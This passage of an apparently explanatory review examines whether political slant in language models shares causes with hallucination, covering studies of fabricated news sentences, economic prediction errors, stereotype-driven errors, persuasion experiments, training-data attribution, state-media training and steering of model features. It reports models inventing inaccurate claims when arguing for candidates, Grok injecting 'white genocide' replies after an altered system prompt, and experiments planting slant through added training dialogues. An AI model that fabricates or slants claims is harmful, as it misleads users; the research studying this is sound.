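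Two very different situations would produce these numbers. Suppose the classifier works as well on sentences as on articles. If a share x of the invented sentences leans left, it will label 0.77x + 0.30(1 − x) of them left. Setting this equal to 0.675 gives x = 0.80, so the true lean would be stronger than the published one. Suppose instead that every invented sentence takes the side of its article, and that the classifier can barely tell the sides apart, calling 70% of left sentences and 63% of right sentences left. The published numbers would then be the same, although the models would add no lean of their own.

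Wang, Cunningham and colleagues compare their 67.5% with an even split, and argue that the classifier can't be responsible because it labels only 53.4% of test articles left. But that figure is for articles, not sentences. A better comparison would be with the supported sentences in the same answers, and they don't report how the classifier labels those. Based on their rates, there are nearly 100,000 of these sentences, so the check would take little work. If the classifier labeled about 50% of them left, that would be strong evidence that invented sentences have a lean of their own. If it labeled about 67% left, that would mean fabrication adds nothing, either because the models' answers lean left throughout or because the classifier tends to call short texts left. People would have to read a sample of the sentences to find out which.

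The hallucination detector is another reason for doubt, since it is about 90% accurate and nobody has validated it specifically on political news. If it wrongly flagged 5% of supported sentences, more than half of GPT-4o-mini's apparent hallucinations would be false alarms. All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so even a sound result might not hold for current ones.

### Wrong answers about economics

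A classifier is unnecessary when questions have known answers. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) took published findings from leading economics and finance journals and asked 20 models to predict whether each effect was positive, negative, mixed or absent. In 1,056 cases, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, as they do about the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of these cases. The researchers used language models to infer what each side would expect, and two economics professors who reviewed a sample accepted over 93% of the classifications. A wrong prediction is a plausible falsehood, and in these cases it can also favor one political side.

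On average, the models were right on 70.3% of the findings that matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% of those that matched the market expectation. The gap shrank from 10.5 to 9.5 points when Lee and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty.

This gap overstates the lean, however. The interventionist side was right in 57.7% of the 878 cases. A model that guessed at random, choosing that side 57.7% of the time, would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist findings and 42.3% of the market ones, but its errors would favour each side equally often (0.423 × 0.577 of all cases in each direction). Lee and colleagues also report the number of errors favouring intervention minus the number favouring markets, divided by all errors. This score would be zero for the random model. It averaged +2.3% for closed models and +7.3% for open ones, and was positive for 15 of the 20. So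 the errors do lean towards intervention, but usually not by much.

Not every model leans this way, also. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points more accurate on market findings than on interventionist ones, and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on both, while GPT-5.2 was still about ten points better on interventionist findings. Across the 20 models, newer releases tended to have smaller or reversed gaps.

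Lee and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of two Qwen models. Post-training made both models more accurate on the contested questions but made their remaining errors more one-sided. The directional score rose from −2.0 to +9.6 in the larger model and from +1.9 to +16.9 in the smaller one. If error and lean had a single cause, we would expect them to fall together, though two models from one family are not much evidence.

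### Arbitrary content, steady direction

Fabrications that vary in content but keep favouring one side have both variance and bias in the statistical sense. When someone repeats an estimate many times, variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average, and bias is how far that average is from the truth. The average squared error is bias² + variance.

Suppose a city's minimum-wage rise had no effect on the number of jobs, and a chatbot with no figures generates three claims that it created 200, 500 and 800 jobs. The average claim is 500, so bias² is 250,000. The variance is 60,000, and the two add up to an average squared error of 310,000. A second chatbot generates claims of −300, 0 and +300 jobs, which have the same variance but zero bias. Both chatbots confabulate to the same degree, but only the first is slanted, because it always reports gains.

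In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition to study how language models fail. They keep the model fixed and sample its answers, usually at least 30 times per question, whereas statisticians using the classical method retrain the model several times and compare the results. They calculate what share of the error is variance. If the share is 0, the model always fails in the same way, and if it is 1, all its errors are inconsistent. In tests that included science questions and coding tasks, the share rose as models reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues did not test political claims, but researchers could use the same method on them.

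Like the theory of guessing, this decomposition needs a right answer. Policy views and the emphasis of a summary don't have one, so the method suits slanted falsehoods better than one-sided selections of true facts. The news study also can't show that the pattern exists within a single question, because it has only one answer from each model for each article. If the labels are right, the direction of the slant is consistent across thousands of articles, but nobody knows whether a model that answered the same question again would invent a different falsehood that leans the same way.

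A steady direction doesn't have to come from a political lean, either. *ParlAI Vote* (2025), which presents a web platform for studying bias in models, examined how models predict European Parliament votes from speeches. When the models were unsure, they tended to predict a vote in favour. That default has no political content, but it caused extra errors about right-wing groups. Models also misread these groups' speeches, taking ideological criticism of a proposal as a wish to improve it. Someone who looked only at which groups the errors affected could easily mistake the default for partisanship.

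### Errors that follow a stereotype

A model can also make mistakes about a text in its prompt because the text contradicts associations the model learned in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, tested this with short stories based on situations in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one story, a neighbour with PTSD has to calm a neighbour with wavy hair to stop her breaking a coffee table. The model must then identify who reacted violently. The right answer is the neighbour with wavy hair, which contradicts the stereotype that people with PTSD are violent.

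Zhang and colleagues wrote three versions of each story, one that contradicted a stereotype, one that agreed with it and one that did not involve it. The versions differed only in the characters' social attributes, so any difference in error rates should be due to those attributes. Their Bias Intervention Dataset has more than 11,000 entries on age, gender, disability, religion and socioeconomic status.

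All seven models tested made the most errors when the story contradicted the stereotype and the fewest when it agreed. Error rates varied a good deal between models. GPT-4o-mini was wrong less than 6% of the time in every version of the story, while Llama 3.2 3B was wrong more than 20% of the time.

The test for whether the differences were real uses the items that a model got right in one version and wrong in another. If b items changed in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Seven models, five kinds of bias and three pairs of versions gave 105 comparisons, of which 85 were significant. Models made significantly more errors when the text contradicted a stereotype than when it was neutral in 34 of 35 comparisons. The evidence that agreement with a stereotype reduces errors was weaker. Only 19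 of the 35 comparisons between the agreeing and neutral versions were significant, and for GPT-4o-mini on gender the difference went the other way.

The largest statistic was 158.5, for Mistral on disability, but the statistic does not measure the size of the effect. If 60 items change one way and 40 the other, it is 4. If 600 change one way and 400 the other, it is 40, although the proportions are the same.

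Zhang and colleagues propose the term "unfairness hallucination" for an error in which the model picks the person with the contrasting social attribute, here the neighbour with PTSD. If the model picks a bystander, such as the guitar owner, they call it a common hallucination. Stereotypes had a significant effect only on unfairness hallucinations. The models were also nearly as confident in these errors as in correct answers, and less confident in common hallucinations. Stereotypes may not explain all of this difference, because the neighbour takes part in the scene and the guitar owner does not, which makes the neighbour a more plausible wrong answer.

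These results suggest that a lean does more than fill gaps, because it affected the models' output even when the right answer was provided. Supplying a missing fact might therefore not always remove a slanted error. However, Zhang and colleagues studied social stereotypes, and they changed the stories rather than the models. Steering a model's partisan lean and then counting its fabrications is a closer test of whether political slant causes hallucination.

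In the news study, the three open models invented more when they read left-leaning articles, the opposite of what we would expect if a left-wing lean worked like these stereotypes. DeepSeek, for example, hallucinated 22.5% of its sentences about left-leaning articles and 20.7% about right-leaning ones. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no difference. This is only weak evidence against the analogy, because the articles on each side may have differed in topic and difficulty.

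### Models told to argue for one side

The clearest difference in accuracy between political sides comes from research on persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a model chat with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, instructing it to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and to stick to facts. A Perplexity model with internet access then fact-checked each message, scoring it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The messages for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than those for Harris.

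The researchers found smaller gaps in the same direction elsewhere. In Canada, messages for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre scored about 3 to 5 points lower than those for the Liberal Mark Carney, depending on the analysis. In Poland, messages for the right-wing Karol Nawrocki scored about 6 points lower than those for the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski. When models argued for or against legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts, accuracy did not differ significantly between the sides.

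None of this is unprompted slant, because the researchers chose which candidate the model promoted. The false claims presumably favoured that candidate, so the direction of a model's fabrications can follow its instructions. The larger number of inaccuracies on one side needs explaining.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, suggests in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that the internet contains more inaccurate claims from the right and that models learn them in training. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, points to imbalances in what the models "know". Wang, Cunningham and colleagues propose that a model is more likely to make errors when arguing for the right because it has to overcome its own leftward lean. Each of these could explain a gap in all three countries, but none explains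 why the American gap was more than three times the size of the others. Something specific to the candidates probably contributed, and Rand singled out the pro-Trump model in comments to Scientific American.

Rand also says that models pressed for more and more facts eventually run out of true ones and start making things up. He offers this to explain a companion study, in which more persuasive models were less accurate, but it does not fit the gap between the sides very well. In Lin and colleagues' regression, the American gap fell from about 35 points in the opening message to about 9 by the fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump messages improved. In Canada, the gap was larger when the researchers told the model to avoid facts (about 7 points) than when it was free to use them (about 2). The large opening gap also appeared when 12 other models wrote only an opening message, with the pro-Trump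 versions scoring 48.7 points lower.

The scores may also measure more than factual error. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee asked whether the claim that Trump managed the COVID response effectively is a checkable fact or a subjective argument. In one of the published examples, the fact-checker gave 75 out of 100 to a passage about Trump's commitment to protecting Social Security and Medicare. It called the statement accurate but objected that the passage did not mention his earlier openness to cuts. This penalizes a one-sided selection of facts, which is slant rather than hallucination.

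Lin and colleagues did validate the fact-checker. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated at only 0.62 with one another. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also agreed on average with its verdicts on all 80 sampled statements. But the panel rated verdicts that the fact-checker had already written, which is an easier test than having the panel score the statements independently.

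Other studies suggest that the gap depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of questions about German politics, GPT showed no false beliefs about the right-leaning parties CDU/CSU and AfD, but some about left-leaning parties. It also rejected claims about the AfD too readily, whether or not it knew much about the subject, which would keep it from accepting false ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers built one fact-checking chatbot to lean left and another to lean right, and had both cite a fact-checking source where possible. The right-leaning chatbot was only slightly less accurate, correctly labelling 85–91% of false headlines and 80–86% of true ones.

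## Slant as reproduction of the training text

David Rand attributed the inaccurate pro-Trump messages to models learning from the internet, which he said contains more false claims from the right. Many researchers similarly think that models learn slant from slanted training text. On this account, a model gives a slanted answer because of what its training text contains, whereas it makes up a birthday because the text lacks the date.

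### From lopsided text to one-sided answers

Suppose the training text includes 300 documents that favour a policy and 100 that oppose it, and many people ask a model to describe the policy. If the model matches its data, 75% of its answers will be favourable. If it always picks the most likely answer, all of them will be. In both cases every argument comes from the documents, so the model has invented nothing, but its answers are still slanted. In the second case they are more slanted than the training text.

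The temperature setting partly controls which of these happens. At temperature 1, the software draws each token according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. At 0.5 it squares the odds. If a single word decides which side the answer takes, 3 to 1 odds of a favourable answer become 9 to 1, so 90% of the answers are favourable.

Training on people's ratings can have a much larger effect, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). Suppose that there are two possible answers and that a share p of raters prefers the first. If the training fully achieves its aim, the probability of the first answer is proportional to

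π_ref · p^(1/β)

where π_ref is the answer's probability before this stage and β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. For the second answer, 1 − p takes the place of p. The exponent 1/β can be 10 or even 100. If 60% of raters prefer the favourable answer and the exponent is 10, the original odds of 3 to 1 grow to about 173 to 1, so 99.4% of answers are favourable. If the raters are evenly divided, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but the formula shows how a modest majority in the text and a small one among raters could together produce a model that almost never gives the other side.

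Models often behave this way when they have to choose. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutrally worded questions on 107 contentious issues, from employer vaccine mandates to whether golf is a sport, and made them pick one of two positions. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. The training text was probably not that lopsided on so many issues, although nobody measured this.

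The number of documents expressing a view is also a poor guide to the number of people who hold it. A press release copied onto 200 websites may count 200 times, while people who don't write online aren't counted. A model could therefore match its training text perfectly and still have a different slant from the public.

To find out whether real slant arises this way, researchers have to connect a model's output to its training text. They do this through training-data attribution, which has three main forms: searching the text for matching passages, estimating the effect of single documents, and comparing the text's overall stance with the model's.

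### Searching for matching passages

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training text of its OLMo models, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of this text for word-for-word matches with a model's answer.

The search is fast because the researchers indexed the corpus in advance. The index lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows it, so a program can look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur anywhere in the corpus and keeps the ones with the rarest words, about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many keywords they share with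 the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. For a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle, for example, it finds web pages with the same words about the 1962 World's Fair, so the user can check where the claim came from.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The model may have learned the phrase elsewhere or put it together from parts. OLMoTrace also misses text that says the same thing in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool still traced fragments of 7 tokens but did much worse than a rival method on passages of more than 15. Paraphrased political arguments would presumably be hard to trace too.

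One-sided answers are even harder to trace to the training text. If a chatbot's answer includes the claim that nobody lost hours after the minimum-wage rise, a researcher can search the training text for that claim. But if the answer mentions only the higher pay, every phrase may match a sound source, and there is no phrase to search for that would explain why the lost hours were left out.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) argues that fragments of a prompt can trigger a hallucination because the model has learned to associate them with certain words, a looser link to the training text than a matching sentence. To find these fragments, the researchers put random pieces of the original prompt into many new sentences and checked which pieces kept producing the same error. They then traced the associations back to Dolma, the training text of an early OLMo model. Slant could work this way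 too, if certain political words in a question reliably brought up one side's vocabulary.

### Estimating the effect of one document

The most direct way to find out whether a document matters is to remove it, train the model again and compare. Doing this for billions of documents is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which they borrowed from statistics. For a training document z and an output z′, the influence is

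I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

- θ\* stands for the model's internal numbers, or parameters, after training.
- L is the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average training loss itself changes as the parameters change.

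The score is high when the adjustments that make z more probable also make z′ more probable. The Hessian corrects for some parameters being much more sensitive than others. It is also the main obstacle to computing the score, because it has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar the two compressed gradients are. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a smaller table of how the compressed gradients vary together. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately, as a product of two small tables. All three rely on the formula's assumptions, which real models usually violate. For example, the formula assumes that training reached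 a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier.

To test the methods, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. For each fact learned only with its supporting sentences, they checked whether the methods picked out those sentences. Among the ten sentences K-FAC scored highest for each fact, only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

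Influence functions may have found the wrong sentences here, or models may learn facts in this roundabout way. The retraining somewhat supports the second explanation. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the share of well-documented facts that the model knew by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. If a fact like a country's capital is this hard to trace, a political lean will probably be harder, since it may come from thousands of documents that each contribute very little. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that should depend on particular examples, so their test is comparatively easy.

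Researchers have begun to apply these methods to opinions, usually ones they planted themselves. *f-INE* (2025) started with a clean set of example dialogues and added 50 that made the model's tone about Joe Biden more negative, so the researchers knew which examples had caused the change. In one of the added dialogues, the answer lists two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, as requested, and adds that critics think they may be "more about optics than effective change". *Assert, don't describe* (2026) cites a case outside the laboratory, in which animal-welfare advocates' edits to Wikipedia changed models' predictions.

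The choice of attribution method can affect who is blamed for a slant. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

### Comparing the corpus with the model

The third approach examines the whole corpus rather than single documents. Researchers measure the corpus's stance and the model's stance on the same set of issues, then check whether the two correlate. The largest such study is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026).

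Researchers sampled documents from the training text of the open model families OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training ones had a political lean. In every corpus, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones.

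Next, another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified documents as supporting or opposing eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. The score for each policy is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. With 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones, the score is 0.5. Ceron and colleagues then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, collected 2,160 answers to each, and scored the answers from −1 to 1 on the same eight policies.

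| Training text | Stage and model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
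| SFT mix | Example dialogues, OLMo 3 | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| DPO mix | Rated answers, OLMo 3 | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

The average correlation is 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that models reproduce the politics of their training text.

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one for each policy, so the intervals are wide. Pythia's interval includes zero, so its correlation is not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the model's many invalid answers. Most of the other correlations come from versions of a single model, OLMo 3.

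The eight points are also less informative than eight unrelated questions would be. The models and the corpora both tend to support the left-wing policies and oppose most of the others, and that alone produces a high correlation. Suppose a corpus and a model both average +0.5 on four policies and −0.5 on the other four, and that within each group their scores vary independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected correlation across all eight policies is still about 0.86, even though the corpus's scores don't predict the model's within either group.

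A correlation also doesn't show whether a model matches its data or exaggerates it. If every score in the model were exactly twice the corresponding score in the corpus, the correlation would still be 1. These results are therefore equally compatible with the 75 to 25 answer and with the far more one-sided ones.

Language models did the labelling, and they make mistakes. On news articles that people had already labelled, the two classifiers together found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted the left. They also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. The rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, because they labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But neutral pages are so numerous that wrongly labelling even 2% of them would account for nearly a third of the political labels. Without relying on these labels,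 Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known lean, and found more from the left in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the imbalance, but less confident about its size.

The most serious difficulty is that the four pretraining corpora are politically very similar, correlating with one another at 0.96 on average. The researchers chose non-overlapping corpora to rule out shared data as an explanation, but Falcon's stances would still match OLMo's training text almost as well as Falcon's own. A match between a model and its own corpus is therefore weak evidence that the slant came from that corpus. Anything else that made models lean left would produce much the same correlations.

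In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 32 questions about whether they agreed with US Supreme Court rulings on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. They also searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. The answers of two OLMo models correlated with the ratings for Dolma, their own training text, at 0.57 and 0.63. The models' answers generally did not correlate significantly with those of Americans who had answered the same questions in surveys.

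These correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues found, but they are based on four times as many data points. A correlation of 0.63 means that differences in the text statistically account for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers.

The source of the slant is still hard to identify. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, including some, such as GPT-4o, whose makers had not disclosed their training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the corpora have similar leanings. Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, was also one of the models tested. If its ratings reflected a slant it shares with other models, the corpora would appear to agree with all of them. Its ratings of 80 documents correlated with human ratings at 0.68, which is good but does not rule out such an effect.

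### Adding text and watching the model

An experiment that changes the training text avoids most of these problems. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese state media published in *Nature*, includes one.

The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for state-coordinated news, meaning articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with these articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most had been copied to other sites. Commercial models had evidently been trained on such text too, since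 they completed between 3% and 10% of phrases typical of state media word for word when given the first ten words.

In an experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small open model that had been trained on little Chinese text, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other web text. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no and described China as a democracy, while the model trained on random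 web text still answered yes.

This experiment is the best evidence that training text can cause slant, because the researchers changed the text and the slant changed as a result. But we can't tell from it how much of the slant in commercial models has this cause. Text added at the end of training, to a model that had read little else in Chinese, probably has a larger effect than the same text mixed into trillions of tokens. The researchers also didn't measure how many facts the model made up, only how favourable its answers were. We would need both measurements to test whether slant and hallucination have a common cause.

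The commercial models behaved as the experiment would predict. People who compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

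DeepSeek may be an exception. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested answers about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that DeepSeek's bias towards Beijing's position was 40 percentage points worse in English than in Chinese. If the model were only reproducing its training text, we would expect the reverse. The researchers suggest that the developers may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, but they call this speculative.

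### Pretraining or post-training?

If slant comes from training text, it could come from the web pages used in pretraining or from the dialogues and ratings used in post-training. The evidence seemed at first to favour post-training. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, and on most of the tests, most of the models scored left of centre. Five base models scored near the centre.

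But the base models' results were almost the same as those of a fake model that answered at random. On average, 42% of their replies were invalid, and when Rozado checked a sample of the automatic scores by hand, he agreed with only 56% of them. He called the result inconclusive. That much noise could easily hide a real lean. For example, if a base model had learned the 75 to 25 split but answered at random six times in ten, it would favour the policy in only 60% of its answers.

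Later work that used other measures found a lean in base models. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado examined models' policy recommendations, their tone about public figures, and how closely their wording matched that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Base models leaned mildly left on all three measures, and only the orientation tests still put them in the centre. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model leaned in the same direction as the finished versions on all eight policies, but more weakly.

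So post-training seems to strengthen a lean that is already there. The political text used for it is more one-sided than the pretraining text. Only 2.6% of OLMo 3's example dialogues had a political lean, but 86% of those leaned left, compared with 64% of the politically leaning documents in Dolma 3. The Qwen models in Lee and colleagues' study of economics would fit this pattern, since their remaining errors became more one-sided after post-training. But Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' views on the Supreme Court cases and their post-training data.

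A small amount of post-training text can give a model an ideological slant. Rozado made one version of GPT-3.5 lean left by training it on 7.6 million tokens of left-wing writing, and another lean right with 6.8 million tokens of right-wing writing. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens. He also suggested that other companies may have spread ChatGPT's slant by training their own models on its answers, although he doubted that this could explain every model he tested.

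National slant may have a different origin from left-right slant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven models on short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the model must say which side acted more justifiably. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, which is not significantly different from 0. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training shifted six of the seven models in the direction expected from the maker's country, although only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

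Qwen's preference also extended to countries that do not exist. Among eight invented names, it favoured Zhaodong most and Bretherland least. Its training text contained nothing about either country, so it must have generalised from how the names sound. Reproduction of the training text, in this broader sense, includes learned associations as well as copied claims. Models relied on similar associations when they used surnames to guess facts about invented people.

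Bladon and Bent concede that the base models may have had preferences that the test didn't reveal. Forced choice also exaggerated the effect for Qwen, whose score fell to +0.84 when it had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing.

The dispute has limited bearing on the comparison with hallucination. Example dialogues are also text, and a model learns from them by predicting the next word, as it does in pretraining, so a slant learned from them still comes from the training text. Only the later training on ratings works differently, because it rewards some of the model's answers over others and can make a slant much stronger than it is in the text.

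### Slant from an instruction

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had altered the bot's instructions without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. Waight and colleagues mention xAI's admission as an example of direct control by a developer, which they contrast with influence through training text.

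These replies were clearly unprompted slant, and neither the training text nor a missing fact explains why they appeared. The model must have learned about the subject in training, but it had the same training the day before, when it answered questions about baseball normally. The replies stopped after xAI corrected the instructions. A slant that appears or disappears overnight in an otherwise unchanged model is therefore more likely to come from the system prompt than from the training text.

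### The errors that most resemble slant

One type of hallucination arises in almost the same way as the lean in the example of 400 documents. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. One example is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They called a model's wrong answers to these questions imitative falsehoods, because the model is repeating claims that are common in its training text, as it also does when it answers correctly. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

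Those scores are out of date, but the idea is still useful. If 300 documents repeat a myth and 100 correct it, a model that matches its data will repeat the myth 75% of the time, and one that always picks the most likely answer will repeat it every time. Like slant, an imitative falsehood is consistent, so asking the model again doesn't expose it. The training text also contains the correction, so the model doesn't lack the information. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text in their proof, and they expect real text to produce even higher error rates.

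Confabulations and imitative falsehoods therefore need different explanations, and only the explanation for imitative falsehoods also applies to slant. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced hallucinations back to training data and likewise found several sources, ranging from incorrect information in the text to complete fabrication.

It is unclear how many hallucinations are imitative. Models that learn from similar web text should repeat the same myths. But Tan and colleagues compared two models and found that they rarely shared the errors that each made consistently, so most of those errors were probably not widespread misconceptions.

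Slant resembles an imitative falsehood only up to a point, because evidence can correct a falsehood but often can't correct a policy view. If 300 documents contain the claim that the minimum-wage rise reduced nobody's hours, payroll records can show that the claim is wrong. But the records can't settle whether the documents are right to call the rise worthwhile, however many hours the youngest staff lost.

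## What is active inside the model when it fabricates and when it leans

A model makes up a birthday because its training text lacks the real one, but it can give a one-sided answer because that text contains more arguments for one side. Both might still involve the same mechanisms inside the model. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so researchers can record what is active while it writes, change that activity and see how the text changes.

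### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer outputs a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. We can treat this list, x, as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Properties of the text, such as whether its tone is positive or negative, often vary along lines in this space, which researchers call directions.

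A common way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from x. For example, a researcher might run the model on thousands of sentences by politicians, record x for each sentence, and train the probe to predict the author's party. A linear probe multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results, and these weights make up the direction.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any labels. It learns a large dictionary of them and rebuilds each x from a few entries:

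x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both poor reconstructions and having many active features, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most.

A probe that can read the party from x shows only that the information is there, since the model may make no use of it. Steering tests this by changing x while the model runs. If d has length 1, the two basic operations are:

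- adding a direction: x′ = x + αd
- removing a direction: x′ = x − (x·d)d

Here α sets how much of d is added, and x·d measures how far x already lies along d. In a toy model with two numbers instead of 4,096, if x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then x·d is 3. Adding d with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Removing d from the original x gives (0, 4), with the second number unchanged.

Steering results should be interpreted carefully, because strong steering can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and a feature's name can be a poor guide to what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active on disclaimers about being an AI. When they amplified it to a medium strength, the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher. At a high strength, the share of answers with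 a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to zero.

### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model knows about the person or thing in a question. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they calculated the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did.

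A few features in the middle layers separated known names from unknown ones well for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which is a useful check because real titles don't have the odd spellings of altered names.

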